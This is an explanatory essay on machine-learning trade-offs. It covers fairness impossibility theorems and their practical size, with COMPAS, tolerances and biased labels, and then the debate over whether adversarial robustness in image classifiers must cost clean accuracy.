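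This argument requires a way of representing data as vectors that captures every possible difference between groups (a characteristic kernel). It also requires criteria that compare averages, although Smola and Smola extend it to some ratios, such as PPV. It does not require unequal base rates or imperfect prediction. The argument covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, but not fairness criteria based on comparing similar individuals or on what caused an outcome.

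Smola and Smola showed that satisfying a finite list of criteria never guarantees that no difference remains. This is not a trade-off, because their argument does not imply that meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet. Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, showed that certain criteria cannot hold together. The criterion violated in Smola and Smola's theorem may also be one that nobody has a reason to care about. Their result is also weaker for a score with few possible values. COMPAS has ten, so comparing the groups at nine cutoffs is enough to show whether their scores have the same distribution. In the COMPAS data, the difference left over after the two best-chosen criteria was already too small to measure.

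Trade-offs return when a list is complete enough to guarantee one of three broad properties of a score. Independence means both groups have the same distribution of scores. Separation means the groups have the same distribution of scores among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency means a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. When base rates differ between the groups, any two of these properties conflict.

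| Properties required together | Scores that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores that carry no information about the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect predictors |
| Independence and sufficiency | None |

The earlier algebra explains the first row. A group's average score is px + (1 − p)y. If that average, x and y are all the same in both groups, subtracting gives 0 = (p₁ − p₂)(x − y). Since p₁ and p₂ differ, x equals y, so reoffenders score no higher on average than anyone else. Repeating the argument with the share of people above each cutoff shows that the score carries no information. The last row holds because groups with the same scores, and the same risk at each score, would have the same base rate. Smola and Smola credit both results to earlier work. Their middle row strengthens the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues by covering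 scores that are not probabilities, such as those of COMPAS.

The first row also implies that when base rates differ, cleaning the data cannot both guarantee fairness and keep the data useful for prediction. Because the differences start in the groups' data, many researchers have tried to train a program to re-describe each person in a way that hides the group but keeps whatever predicts the outcome. Any model that used these descriptions would then be fair automatically. This would require the descriptions to satisfy both independence and separation, but with different base rates, descriptions that satisfy both have no predictive value. A program can still hide part of the group information and keep part of the predictive value, but the trade-off gets worse as the base rates move apart.

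## Sizing the fairness conflict in practice and asking which criteria matter

Although the fairness theorems rule out exact equality between groups, a court might accept error rates that differ by a few percentage points. Whether a tool can keep the difference that small depends on the base rates, the tool's accuracy and how the court measures the difference.

### Allowing a few points of difference

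In the earlier example, 50 percent of people in the first group and 30 percent in the second reoffend. When both groups had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 70 percent and a false negative rate of 30 percent, their false positive rates were 30 and 13 percent. If the court tolerates a difference of 5 points in each of the three rates, the label could have a PPV of 72.5 percent in the first group and 67.5 percent in the second, with false negative rates of 32.5 and 27.5 percent. The false positive rates would then be about 26 and 15 percent, still more than 5 points apart. If the PPV and false negative rate still average 70 and 30 percent across the two groups, the court would have to tolerate differences of about 7.5 points for all three rates to be within the limit.

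A more accurate label more easily keeps the differences between groups within a tolerance. If its PPV is 91 percent in the first group and 89 percent in the second, and it misses 10 percent of reoffenders in both, the false positive rates are about 9 and 5 percent. No rate differs by more than 5 points between the groups, but people who would not reoffend are nearly twice as likely to get the high-risk label if they belong to the first group. The same label can therefore pass a tolerance set in points and fail one set in ratios.

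Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied how much room such tolerances leave. They derived a formula for a similar set of three measures, with overall accuracy in place of PPV. If the base rates differ by d and each measure may differ by up to t, then the share of all pairs of false positive and false negative rates that remain possible is

4t/d − 4t²/d².

When the base rates differ by 20 points, 36 percent of the pairs remain at a tolerance of 2 points, 75 percent at 5 points, and all of them at 10 points. These shares make the conflict look somewhat milder than it is, because half of all pairs describe classifiers that do no better than guessing. Bell and colleagues found no such formula for PPV in place of accuracy, so they counted the possible combinations by computer. At a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations when the base rates differed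 by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50 percent.

They then turned to five real datasets, covering exams in Ukraine, students in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and an American census survey. For each outcome and grouping, they searched for a list of people to select, 30 percent of them wrongly. The false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV of each group had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. Such a list existed for at least one list size in 29 of 32 cases, and for every size in 15. These five cases show the range:

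| Outcome and groups | Base rates | List sizes that worked (share of all people) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, women and men | 44% and 49% | all |
| Commuting time, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian exam, women and men | 4% and 11% | none |
| German exam, rural and urban students | 27% and 9% | none |

These results are weaker than they look because the search used the true outcomes. It showed that a suitable list exists, but not that a model could find one using only information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues leave that problem open. In the diabetes data, short lists could also pass the test easily. If a program reaches 10 percent of the patients in one group and 2 percent in another, its false negative rates are 90 and 98 percent. Their ratio is about 1.09, well within the limits, although patients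 in the first group are five times as likely to get help.

### Finding the best compromise for an existing score

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for developers to adjust an existing risk score. The method sorts the scores into bins and sets, for each group, the probability of moving a person from one bin to another. It looks for the probabilities that move scores as little as possible while keeping violations of independence, separation and sufficiency within set limits.

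Sufficiency makes the search difficult because it compares ratios whose numerators and denominators both depend on the adjustment. An ordinary solver may stop at a solution that is only better than nearby ones. Hsu and colleagues rewrote the problem as an integer program, which lets a solver find the best solution overall and calculate how far a given solution could be from it. After ten minutes, the solutions on eight datasets were on average within 2 to 17 percent of the best possible value. COMPAS was the hardest dataset.

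The adjustment barely reduced accuracy on new data. In a test on American poverty data, the chance of ranking a random pair of people correctly stayed at 83 percent. The violation of independence fell from 2.1 to 1.1 points and that of separation from 3.3 to 1.4, while the violation of sufficiency rose from 14.7 to 15.5, which was within the noise. In further experiments that averaged over the random moves between bins, all three violations fell, though none disappeared.

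These violations measure the largest difference in any one bin, so they can be small even when the groups differ greatly overall. The comparison of solvers used 50 bins and a tolerance of 3 points. Suppose each of the top 25 bins holds 3.5 percent of one group and 0.5 percent of the other, and the bottom 25 bins hold the reverse. The groups differ by 3 points in every bin, which meets the limit for independence, yet 87.5 percent of one group and 12.5 percent of the other fall in the top 25 bins. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions differ from those of Kleinberg and colleagues and that the theorem still holds.

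### How the base-rate gap limits useful predictions

Some of the remaining conflict has an exact minimum size. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders labeled high risk, and FPR the false positive rate. A group with base rate p has a selection rate (the share of its members labeled high risk) of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

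gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

The last term, which Smola and Smola call the predictive signal, measures how well the label predicts the outcome. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. With base rates of 50 and 30 percent, a TPR of 70 percent and an FPR of 20 percent, the label selects 45 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second. This 10-point gap equals the 20-point gap in base rates multiplied by the signal of 0.5.

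Smola and Smola prove a more general limit, which also allows the error rates to differ:

signal ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

A signal of 0.5 therefore requires at least 10 points of combined unfairness when base rates differ by 20 points, but at least 2.5 when they differ by 5. In a dataset on income, the base rates for men and women differed by 19.9 points, so a signal of 0.3 would require at least 6 points of combined unfairness. The same signal would require at least 4 points in the COMPAS data, where the gap between Black and white defendants was 13.2 points, and at least 2.6 in another income dataset, where the gap between white and non-white Californians was 8.6.

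A developer can reach this limit by starting with a rule that has equal error rates and giving a randomly chosen share of people the same fixed answer. This reduces the signal and the selection gap by the same proportion. The method works up to the strongest signal that any rule with equal error rates can have. In the COMPAS data, the best signal was about 0.31 for the group harder to predict and 0.37 for the other. Requiring equal error rates limited the signal to 0.31 for both groups, which made predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other.

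The limit follows from algebra, so more data cannot change it. But it applies to the sum of selection gaps and error gaps, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight. A court that cares about equal error rates but not equal selection rates has no reason to give up predictive signal to shrink that sum.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Many researchers have assumed that making a classifier fairer must make it less accurate. This claim differs from the theorems about conflicting criteria, because it can concern a single criterion. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested it in four settings where an organization can help only a limited number of cases:

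- Johnson County, Kansas, can offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, cannot inspect all of its roughly 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. The test used a list of 500.
- El Salvador's education ministry has too little money to support every student at risk of dropping out. The test used the 10,000 at highest risk in one region.
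- DonorsChoose, a charity, lets teachers raise money for classroom projects. The researchers imagined a service that could help 1,000 projects likely to miss their target.

The researchers measured accuracy by precision (another name for PPV) among the cases on the list, and fairness by how equal recall, the share of cases in need that the list reaches, was across groups. The unadjusted models had large disparities. In Kansas, recall was about 50 percent higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity between students of the usual age and older ones reached 250 percent. The researchers then gave each group its own cutoff to equalize recall while keeping the list the same length. They set the cutoffs on one period's data and tested them on the next. Recall became much more equal, and average precision changed by no more than 1 point in any setting.

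Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists explain the result. If the last person on the list and the first person below it are about equally likely to need help, swapping them changes who benefits without wasting a place. The researchers found the same pattern at several list lengths in Kansas, but they expect larger losses when a program selects so many people that the cutoff falls where need is rarer. Losses could also be larger when a model predicts much less well for one group. COMPAS labeled a large share of defendants high risk, so the result may not apply to it.

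Their study is a good counterexample to the claim that fairness always requires a large trade-off. They equalized only recall, so it doesn't show that several criteria can be met at once. The study also looked at programs that give help, where the main worry is missing someone in need. False positives may matter more in a program that punishes people.

### When biased labels create an apparent cost

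An accuracy score compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it can be wrong if the records are. Suppose a lender's best available rule would accept 900 applicants from a disadvantaged group, of whom 600 would repay and 300 would not. The lender's records contain all 300 defaults but only 200 of the repayments. According to these records, rejecting everyone is correct 60 percent of the time and accepting everyone is correct 40 percent. In reality, accepting all 900 is correct 67 percent of the time. A lender that relied on the records would think the better rule lowered accuracy among these applicants by 20 percentage points, when it raised it by 33.

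Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint called equal opportunity can correct this mistake. It requires the rule to accept the same share of recorded repayers in both groups. Losing repayments at random doesn't change the share of repayers that the best rule accepts, so that rule still satisfies the constraint. A rule that rejected everyone in the disadvantaged group would also have to reject every repayer in the other group, which would produce many errors even on the biased records. If the other group is large enough and outcomes are not too noisy, the rule that is most accurate on the biased records, among those that satisfy the constraint, is also the most accurate on the true outcomes.

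The result depends on the constraint matching the bias. Equal opportunity also works when repayments have been wrongly recorded as defaults, but requiring equal false positive rates as well can then exclude the best rule. Requiring equal selection rates fails in both cases. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data, equally accurate best rules for the two groups and equal true base rates. Equal base rates are one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems, so the result doesn't conflict with those theorems. Blum and Stangl consider equal base rates realistic for some crimes, even where arrest rates differ widely.

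*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the proof to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier is already fair and meets a robustness condition. The result therefore assumes that fairness and accuracy did not conflict to begin with.

*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan) criticized researchers who blame biased labels for unfairness and then use the same labels to measure accuracy. Wick and his colleagues varied the amount and type of bias in controlled experiments, and the tension between fairness and accuracy disappeared once they accounted for the bias. A NeurIPS reviewer (2019) objected that all the experiments used synthetic data and that the proposed method assumed fair unlabeled data. The objection matters because nobody can tell how biased the records are from the records alone. To prove that a measured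 loss of accuracy isn't real, researchers need outside evidence, such as surveys of offending to compare with arrest records.

### Which criteria fairness requires

Violating a fairness criterion may be no loss if fairness does not require it. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that fairness does not require most of them. He imagined people split between two rooms, each holding a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that chance as the score and predicts heads if it is above 50 percent, ignoring which room the person is in. Hedden considered this predictor perfectly fair because it treats everyone according to their own coin and could not be more accurate.

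Now suppose the first room has ten coins with a 90 percent chance of heads and ten with a 10 percent chance, while the second has ten at 60 percent and ten at 40. On average, half the coins in each room land heads. The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but the expected false positive rate is 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second. The expected false negative rates are also 10 and 40 percent, and PPV is 90 percent in the first room and 60 percent in the second. To make these rates equal, the predictor would have to become less accurate or treat identical coins differently depending on the room. Hedden concluded that calibration within groups might be a requirement of fairness but that the other common criteria are not, though violating them may still be evidence of unfairness.

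In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied that the example doesn't cover most real predictions. A coin's chance of landing heads is a property of that coin, while a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other people who seem similar. A score of 60 percent may therefore reflect ignorance about the defendant. If a court has collected few useful facts about one group, people in that group will get middling scores and suffer more errors, even if their true risks vary as widely as anyone else's. Someone who accepts Hedden's argument could say that the unfairness lies in how the data was collected, and that unequal error rates are only a symptom. Both sides could still agree that the remedy is to collect better information.

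Hedden's argument weakens the case that every fair predictor must have equal error rates. It doesn't show that a court should ignore them, because it concerns only the predictions themselves, and a fair prediction can still lead to an unjust punishment.

Ben Green started from this wider view in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), arguing that the theorems seem to leave no way out because they cover a single decision and assume everything around it is fixed, including the inequalities that make base rates differ and the consequences of the label. Reformers can instead try to reduce those inequalities, or change the decision so that less depends on it. In the earlier example, a high-risk label added twelve months to a sentence, and the racial gap in punishment was about 2.6 months. If the label added one month, the same error rates would produce a gap of about a week.

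This makes the theorem's conclusion matter less, though the proof still holds. It offers little to a judge who must decide a case under existing law, or to a developer with no power over sentencing. As long as the decision remains, someone has to choose a score and a cutoff. But Green's argument shows that choosing among criteria is not the only option, and that a legislature may do more for fairness than a better algorithm could.

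Calibration provably conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. Working out how large the remaining gaps must be takes both algebra and measurement, and the answer for one tool or population may not hold for another. In four programs with limited places, equalizing recall caused almost no measured loss of precision. No proof or dataset can determine whether a 5-point gap is acceptable, or how many wrongful detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime. These are value judgments, and the people who run a court or an aid program have to make them before they can say which trade-off they face.

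## Checking a theorem's assumptions on real data: robustness and accuracy

The fairness theorems apply to COMPAS because the groups' base rates differ, which anyone can check from the records. Researchers have also proved that robust classifiers must lose accuracy in certain problems. It is harder to check whether those proofs apply to photographs, because the proofs depend on how images of different classes are distributed.

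An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the alteration, within a set limit, that most increases the model's error on each training image, then adjusts the model to do better on the altered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their ordinary network classified 92.2 percent of unaltered images correctly and none of the altered ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images to 41.9 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.6 percent. Training on an equal mix of the two gave 37.6 percent on altered images and 84.7 percent on unaltered ones. To show that such a loss may be inevitable, they constructed a simple problem in which they could prove that it is.

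### One strong feature and many weak ones

In this problem, a classifier must guess a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each example has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, which matches the label 95 percent of the time. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η when the label is +1 and −η when it is −1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the correct sign about 99.9 percent of the time. On unaltered examples, a classifier that follows the average easily beats one that follows the strong feature.

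If an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, the strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign stays the same. But the weak features shift from a center of 0.03 to −0.03, where they would be for the opposite label. The classifier that uses their average is now wrong 99.9 percent of the time, while the one that uses the strong feature is still right 95 percent of the time.

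A cleverer combination of features cannot escape the problem. Say that the weak features "point to" a label when they come from the bell curves for that label. Let a be the chance that a classifier goes against both kinds of feature when they agree, and c the chance that it sides with the strong feature when they conflict, averaged over the two labels. On unaltered examples the weak features always point to the true label, so the two kinds agree 95 percent of the time. The clean error is therefore

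δ = 0.95a + 0.05c.

Under attack the weak features always point to the wrong label. In 95 percent of cases the strong feature is right, so the features conflict, and the classifier succeeds only by siding with the strong one. In the other 5 percent everything points to the wrong label, and the classifier succeeds only by going against it all. Hence

accuracy under this attack = 0.95c + 0.05a.

Multiplying the first equation by 19 gives 19δ = 18.05a + 0.95c, which is at least as large as the robust accuracy. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy therefore has at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent has at most 76 percent. At 95 percent clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95 percent, and a classifier reaches it by using only the strong feature. To exceed 95 percent on clean examples, a classifier must predict against the strong feature when the weak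 ones disagree with it, and the adversary can create that disagreement at will.

The proof covers every classifier, including one designed with complete knowledge of the distribution, so the trade-off is fundamental for this problem and comes from the data distribution. The proof doesn't settle whether the same is true of real images. Tsipras and colleagues found some sign of the same mechanism when they trained linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values, to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way used even pixels that were only faintly related to the digit, while adversarially trained ones ignored those pixels. This supports their explanation for linear classifiers, but it doesn't show that every accurate classifier must rely on fragile patterns.

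### What other proofs assume

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an adversary can push across a decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Boundary error equals the drop in accuracy under attack, which was 18.3 points for the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel took from the RobustBench leaderboard. The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a trade-off, since both errors could be zero.

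Zhang and colleagues illustrated a trade-off with points on a line whose labels alternate in stripes, each as wide as the largest permitted alteration. A classifier that labels every unaltered point correctly has no natural error, but an adversary can push every point into a neighboring stripe, so its robust error is 100 percent. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50 percent. They also turned their analysis into a training method called TRADES. It rewards correct answers on unaltered images and penalizes the model when an alteration changes its output. The developer chooses how heavily to weight the penalty.

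A third explanation is that researchers have been searching among classifiers that are too simple. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, describes inputs with many features, each +1 or −1, that match the label 51 percent of the time. With 100,000 features, the sum has a typical size of about 2,000, and its sign almost always matches the label. An adversary who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. No linear classifier is robust in this example, but a classifier that first rounds every feature back to +1 or −1 removes the alteration completely, so the trade-off exists only among the simple classifiers.

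Rounding takes little computation, but Nakkiran also gave an example in which a robust classifier needs exponentially more computation than an ordinary one. Each input contains a hard puzzle with its answer written faintly beside it. An ordinary classifier reads the answer, but an adversary can erase it, so a robust classifier has to solve the puzzle.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proved a result that doesn't depend on one invented distribution. For any classifier, clean error plus robust error is at least the share of inputs within the adversary's reach of a decision boundary. This follows from Zhang and colleagues' equation, since each of these inputs is either already misclassified or vulnerable to attack. Robustness must therefore reduce accuracy if every highly accurate classifier has boundaries close to many inputs.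 The trade-off is conditional, despite the word "fundamental" in the title, and someone still has to show that a given set of images meets the condition.

| Result | What it rules out | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | High clean and robust accuracy together, for any classifier | The strong feature sometimes errs, and the adversary can reverse the weak ones |
| Zhang and colleagues, stripes | Robustness in a perfectly accurate classifier | Opposite classes lie within the adversary's reach |
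| Nakkiran, rounding | Robust linear classifiers | The classifier is linear |
| Nakkiran, puzzle | Robust classifiers that run quickly | The robust answer is very hard to compute |
| Bahmani | Low clean and robust error together | Accurate classifiers have boundaries near many inputs |

### Measuring the distance between classes

The stripes example does not apply if opposite classes lie far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four image collections by searching for the closest pair of images with different labels. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

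| Collection | Usual limit on alterations | Distance needed (twice the limit) | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

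On CIFAR-10, the usual limit on an adversary's change to each color value is 0.031, or 8 out of 255. Any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 out of 255 in some color value. Yang and colleagues describe the separation across datasets as 3 to 7 times the usual alteration, but it has to be more than twice the alteration, because otherwise an adversary could move two images from different classes to the same point. SVHN has the narrowest margin, with a separation about 1.5 times the distance needed.

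They then proved that such a gap is enough for a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class, since it belongs to that class, and at least 2r from every other class. If an adversary moves the image by ε, each of these distances changes by at most ε, so the altered image is at most ε from the cat class and at least 2r − ε from every other class. The cat class is still the nearest if ε is smaller than r.

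In CIFAR-10, an attacked image of a cat is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. These distances also change gradually as the image changes, so a classifier can be accurate and still have boundaries that are away from the images. The condition in Bahmani's theorem therefore does not hold for this data.

This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, whose invented classes overlap. Their weak features follow bell curves, which have no end, so any combination of values can occur with either label, and the strong feature sometimes doesn't match the label. Yang and colleagues concluded that classes of real images don't overlap and that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". The proof is sound, so the conclusion depends on whether the classes are as far apart as their samples suggest.

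### How much the samples reveal

The theorem requires a gap between all possible cats and all possible dogs, not only those in the collection. Tsipras and colleagues' problem shows that a sample can be misleading about this gap. Suppose someone draws 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each. With so many random features, any two examples with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of them, while the adversary needs to change each feature by only 0.06. The classes would seem very far apart by the measure Yang and colleagues used for images, yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new examples.

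Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argued that close pairs must be rare, because the test sets contain none. But the trade-off exists in the invented problem, where close pairs are also too rare to turn up. Their measurements do refute the simpler claim that an adversary can turn the images in these collections into images of another class.

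Earlier work on the same question is also limited to the images in hand. If an adversary can make a cat picture and a dog picture identical, a classifier can get at most one of them right. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this fact to calculate the lowest robust error any classifier could have. For a finite collection with two classes, the minimum number of mistakes is the largest number of such pairs that can be formed without using an image twice. Yang and colleagues report that this minimum is zero for standard collections at the usual limits on the adversary's changes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extended the approach to all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

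A newer theorem doesn't require a gap between classes. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allowed two classes to overlap, as long as one gives way to the other steadily across the most accurate boundary. They proved that the most robust classifier's boundary is then at most a constant times ε from the most accurate one if the accurate boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. Very small alterations therefore move the boundary very little. But the constant depends on the data, and nobody knows it for photographs, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 8 out of 255 is small enough.

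Morris and colleagues describe the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but its proof covers all classifiers. Both theorems can be true because a strong feature with only two possible values violates the newer theorem's requirement that the data vary continuously.

### Duplicates and doubtful labels

Some of the images broke the separation. The SVHN training set contained the same picture twice, once labeled as a one and once as a five, along with a very noisy image. Yang and colleagues removed these three images, out of 73,257, before reporting the distance of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet they found three duplicated pictures, with one copy labeled as a cat and the other as a dog, and two noisy images. With these images included, the smallest distance in both datasets was zero or close to it, so the theorem strictly did not apply. This matters little in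 practice, because a classifier that got all these images wrong would lose less than 0.01 percent of its accuracy.

Ordinary uncertainty about labels could matter more. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) notes that human annotators can give uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images. This uncertainty doesn't show in the dataset because each image has a single label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. They estimated that such uncertainty limits certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful attack, to 67.49 percent on CIFAR-10. The best existing method had reached 62.84 percent.

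That ceiling may be too low, since the same RobustBench model classified 75.3 percent of attacked images correctly. The comparison isn't exact, because attacks can miss weaknesses that a proof would expose. Uncertain labels also limit clean accuracy, so they create a trade-off only if the adversary can exploit the uncertainty, for instance by altering a fairly clear image of a cat so that it is closer to images that could show either a cat or a dog.

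### Whether anyone can find the classifier

Even if the classes are far apart, Yang and colleagues' classifier requires every possible member of each class, and a developer has only a sample. The guarantee no longer holds for a new cat photograph, because its distance to the nearest cat in the sample is above zero and may be greater than its distance to some dog in the sample.

Yang and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the test images. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the networks classified at least 99.9 percent of these images correctly, with or without an attack. This shows that networks of a standard design can represent an accurate and robust classifier for those images. It is weak evidence about new images, because the networks were tested on the same images they were trained on.

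A network may have to be impractically large to classify new images robustly. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid of widely spaced points, each nudged slightly above or below a flat surface. The label depends only on the direction of the nudge, so a linear classifier gets every point right. But an adversary can erase the nudge, so a robust classifier must store an arbitrary label for each place on the grid. The number of places grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and so does the size of the network needed.

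This is a worst case, since the labels of real images are not arbitrary. Images also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. Li and colleagues cite work that reduced MNIST's 784 pixels to about 10 dimensions, and they proved that the network can be much smaller for such data, though its size may still grow exponentially with the reduced number of dimensions. A robust classifier can also be hard to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes problems in which a robust classifier exists and enough data would identify it, but a broad class of algorithms, those that learn only from statistical averages of the data, cannot find it efficiently.

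There is better evidence that the training method causes part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8 percent of unaltered training images but only 83.5 percent of unaltered test images. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorized details. With one TRADES setting on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. With the same setting on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 85.6 to 86.4 percent and robust accuracy from 46.6 to 49.0 percent.

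Since both kinds of accuracy rose, the earlier networks had not reached the best attainable trade-off. Raising the weight on the TRADES penalty did not always trade one kind for the other either, since going from 1 to 3 without dropout slightly improved both on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had higher clean accuracy, at 93.8 percent. The experiments therefore show only that some of the loss of accuracy was incidental.

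### Human vision as an existence proof

People recognize most pictures easily, and alterations too small to see do not seem to mislead them. Nakkiran therefore rejected the explanation that robust image classifiers do not exist, and looked for the cause in the kinds of classifier that researchers use. If human vision really is both accurate and robust, it proves that a classifier can be both, which measurements of image collections could not prove.

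Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. Their theorem allows for a person who gets 95 percent of images right with or without an attack, because that person is like the classifier that uses only the strong feature. To refute a trade-off at the highest accuracies on CIFAR-10, people would have to match the best ordinary model's 99.5 percent and keep that accuracy under attack. Tsipras and colleagues added that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may depend on fragile patterns and lose accuracy when robust training removes those patterns. That would explain the observed loss but make it incidental.

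Human robustness is also harder to test. Researchers can use a network's weights to calculate which tiny changes to an image are most likely to cause an error, but they can't do this for a brain. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier can be far more robust than today's models and still be fairly accurate, but much weaker evidence that it can be that robust without losing the last few points of clean accuracy.

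## Adding training data to see whether the cost of robustness shrinks

Robust classifiers may lose clean accuracy only because they were trained on too few images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which could be enough to train an accurate network but not one that is also robust. To test this, a researcher can train an ordinary and a robust network on increasingly large samples and compare their clean accuracy at each size. A gap that falls toward zero comes from finite data, while one that levels off above zero has some other source.

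Researchers usually run out of images before they can see whether the cost levels off above zero or keeps falling towards it. Suppose the cost is 10 points with 10,000 images, 6 with 20,000 and 4 with 40,000. The second drop is half the first, and if every further doubling halves the drop again, the cost will level off at 2 points. But a curve that falls slowly to zero passes within 0.3 points of the same three measurements, and chance differences between training runs could easily hide a gap that small.

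### Two curves that seem to disagree

Tsipras and colleagues compared clean accuracy at different training set sizes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. They attributed this to the altered images acting as extra examples, which teach the network to ignore changes that don't matter. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. They took this loss as support for their theorem, in which robustness reduces accuracy however much data there is.

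Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) reported an apparently opposite trend in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. The cost of robustness shrank as they increased the training set from 1,250 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they expected it to vanish with enough images. They allowed the adversary to change each color value by 1 to 4 out of 255.

On CIFAR-10 the two groups disagree less than it seems. Tsipras and colleagues measured a 2.1-point drop in accuracy when they trained on the full dataset with a limit of 2 out of 255 and an equal mix of altered and unaltered images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports a 1.9-point drop under the same conditions with a different network. The 2019 curve also leaves out the smallest samples because networks trained on them were too inaccurate. Raghunathan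 and colleagues noted that with about 100 images the robust network was sometimes slightly better, which agrees with the earlier result.

The cost of robustness may start below zero, rise and then fall as training data is added. Min, Chen and Karbasi proved in 2020 that it can rise and then fall to zero in a simplified problem with a weak adversary, according to Raghunathan and colleagues. If the adversary can make changes large enough to alter the correct answer, some cost remains even with unlimited data.

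The results do conflict on MNIST. With a limit of 0.3 on changes to each pixel, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 99.3 to 97.4 percent, while Raghunathan and colleagues found no loss at the same limit. Their robust network was more accurate than the ordinary one when trained on small samples and equally accurate when trained on large ones. They attributed the earlier loss to unfinished training. Different starting weights made adversarial training converge faster and removed the loss, but had no effect on ordinary training. If they are right, the training method caused the MNIST loss, and an accuracy loss that levels off above zero as data is added may mean only that the robust network needed better training.

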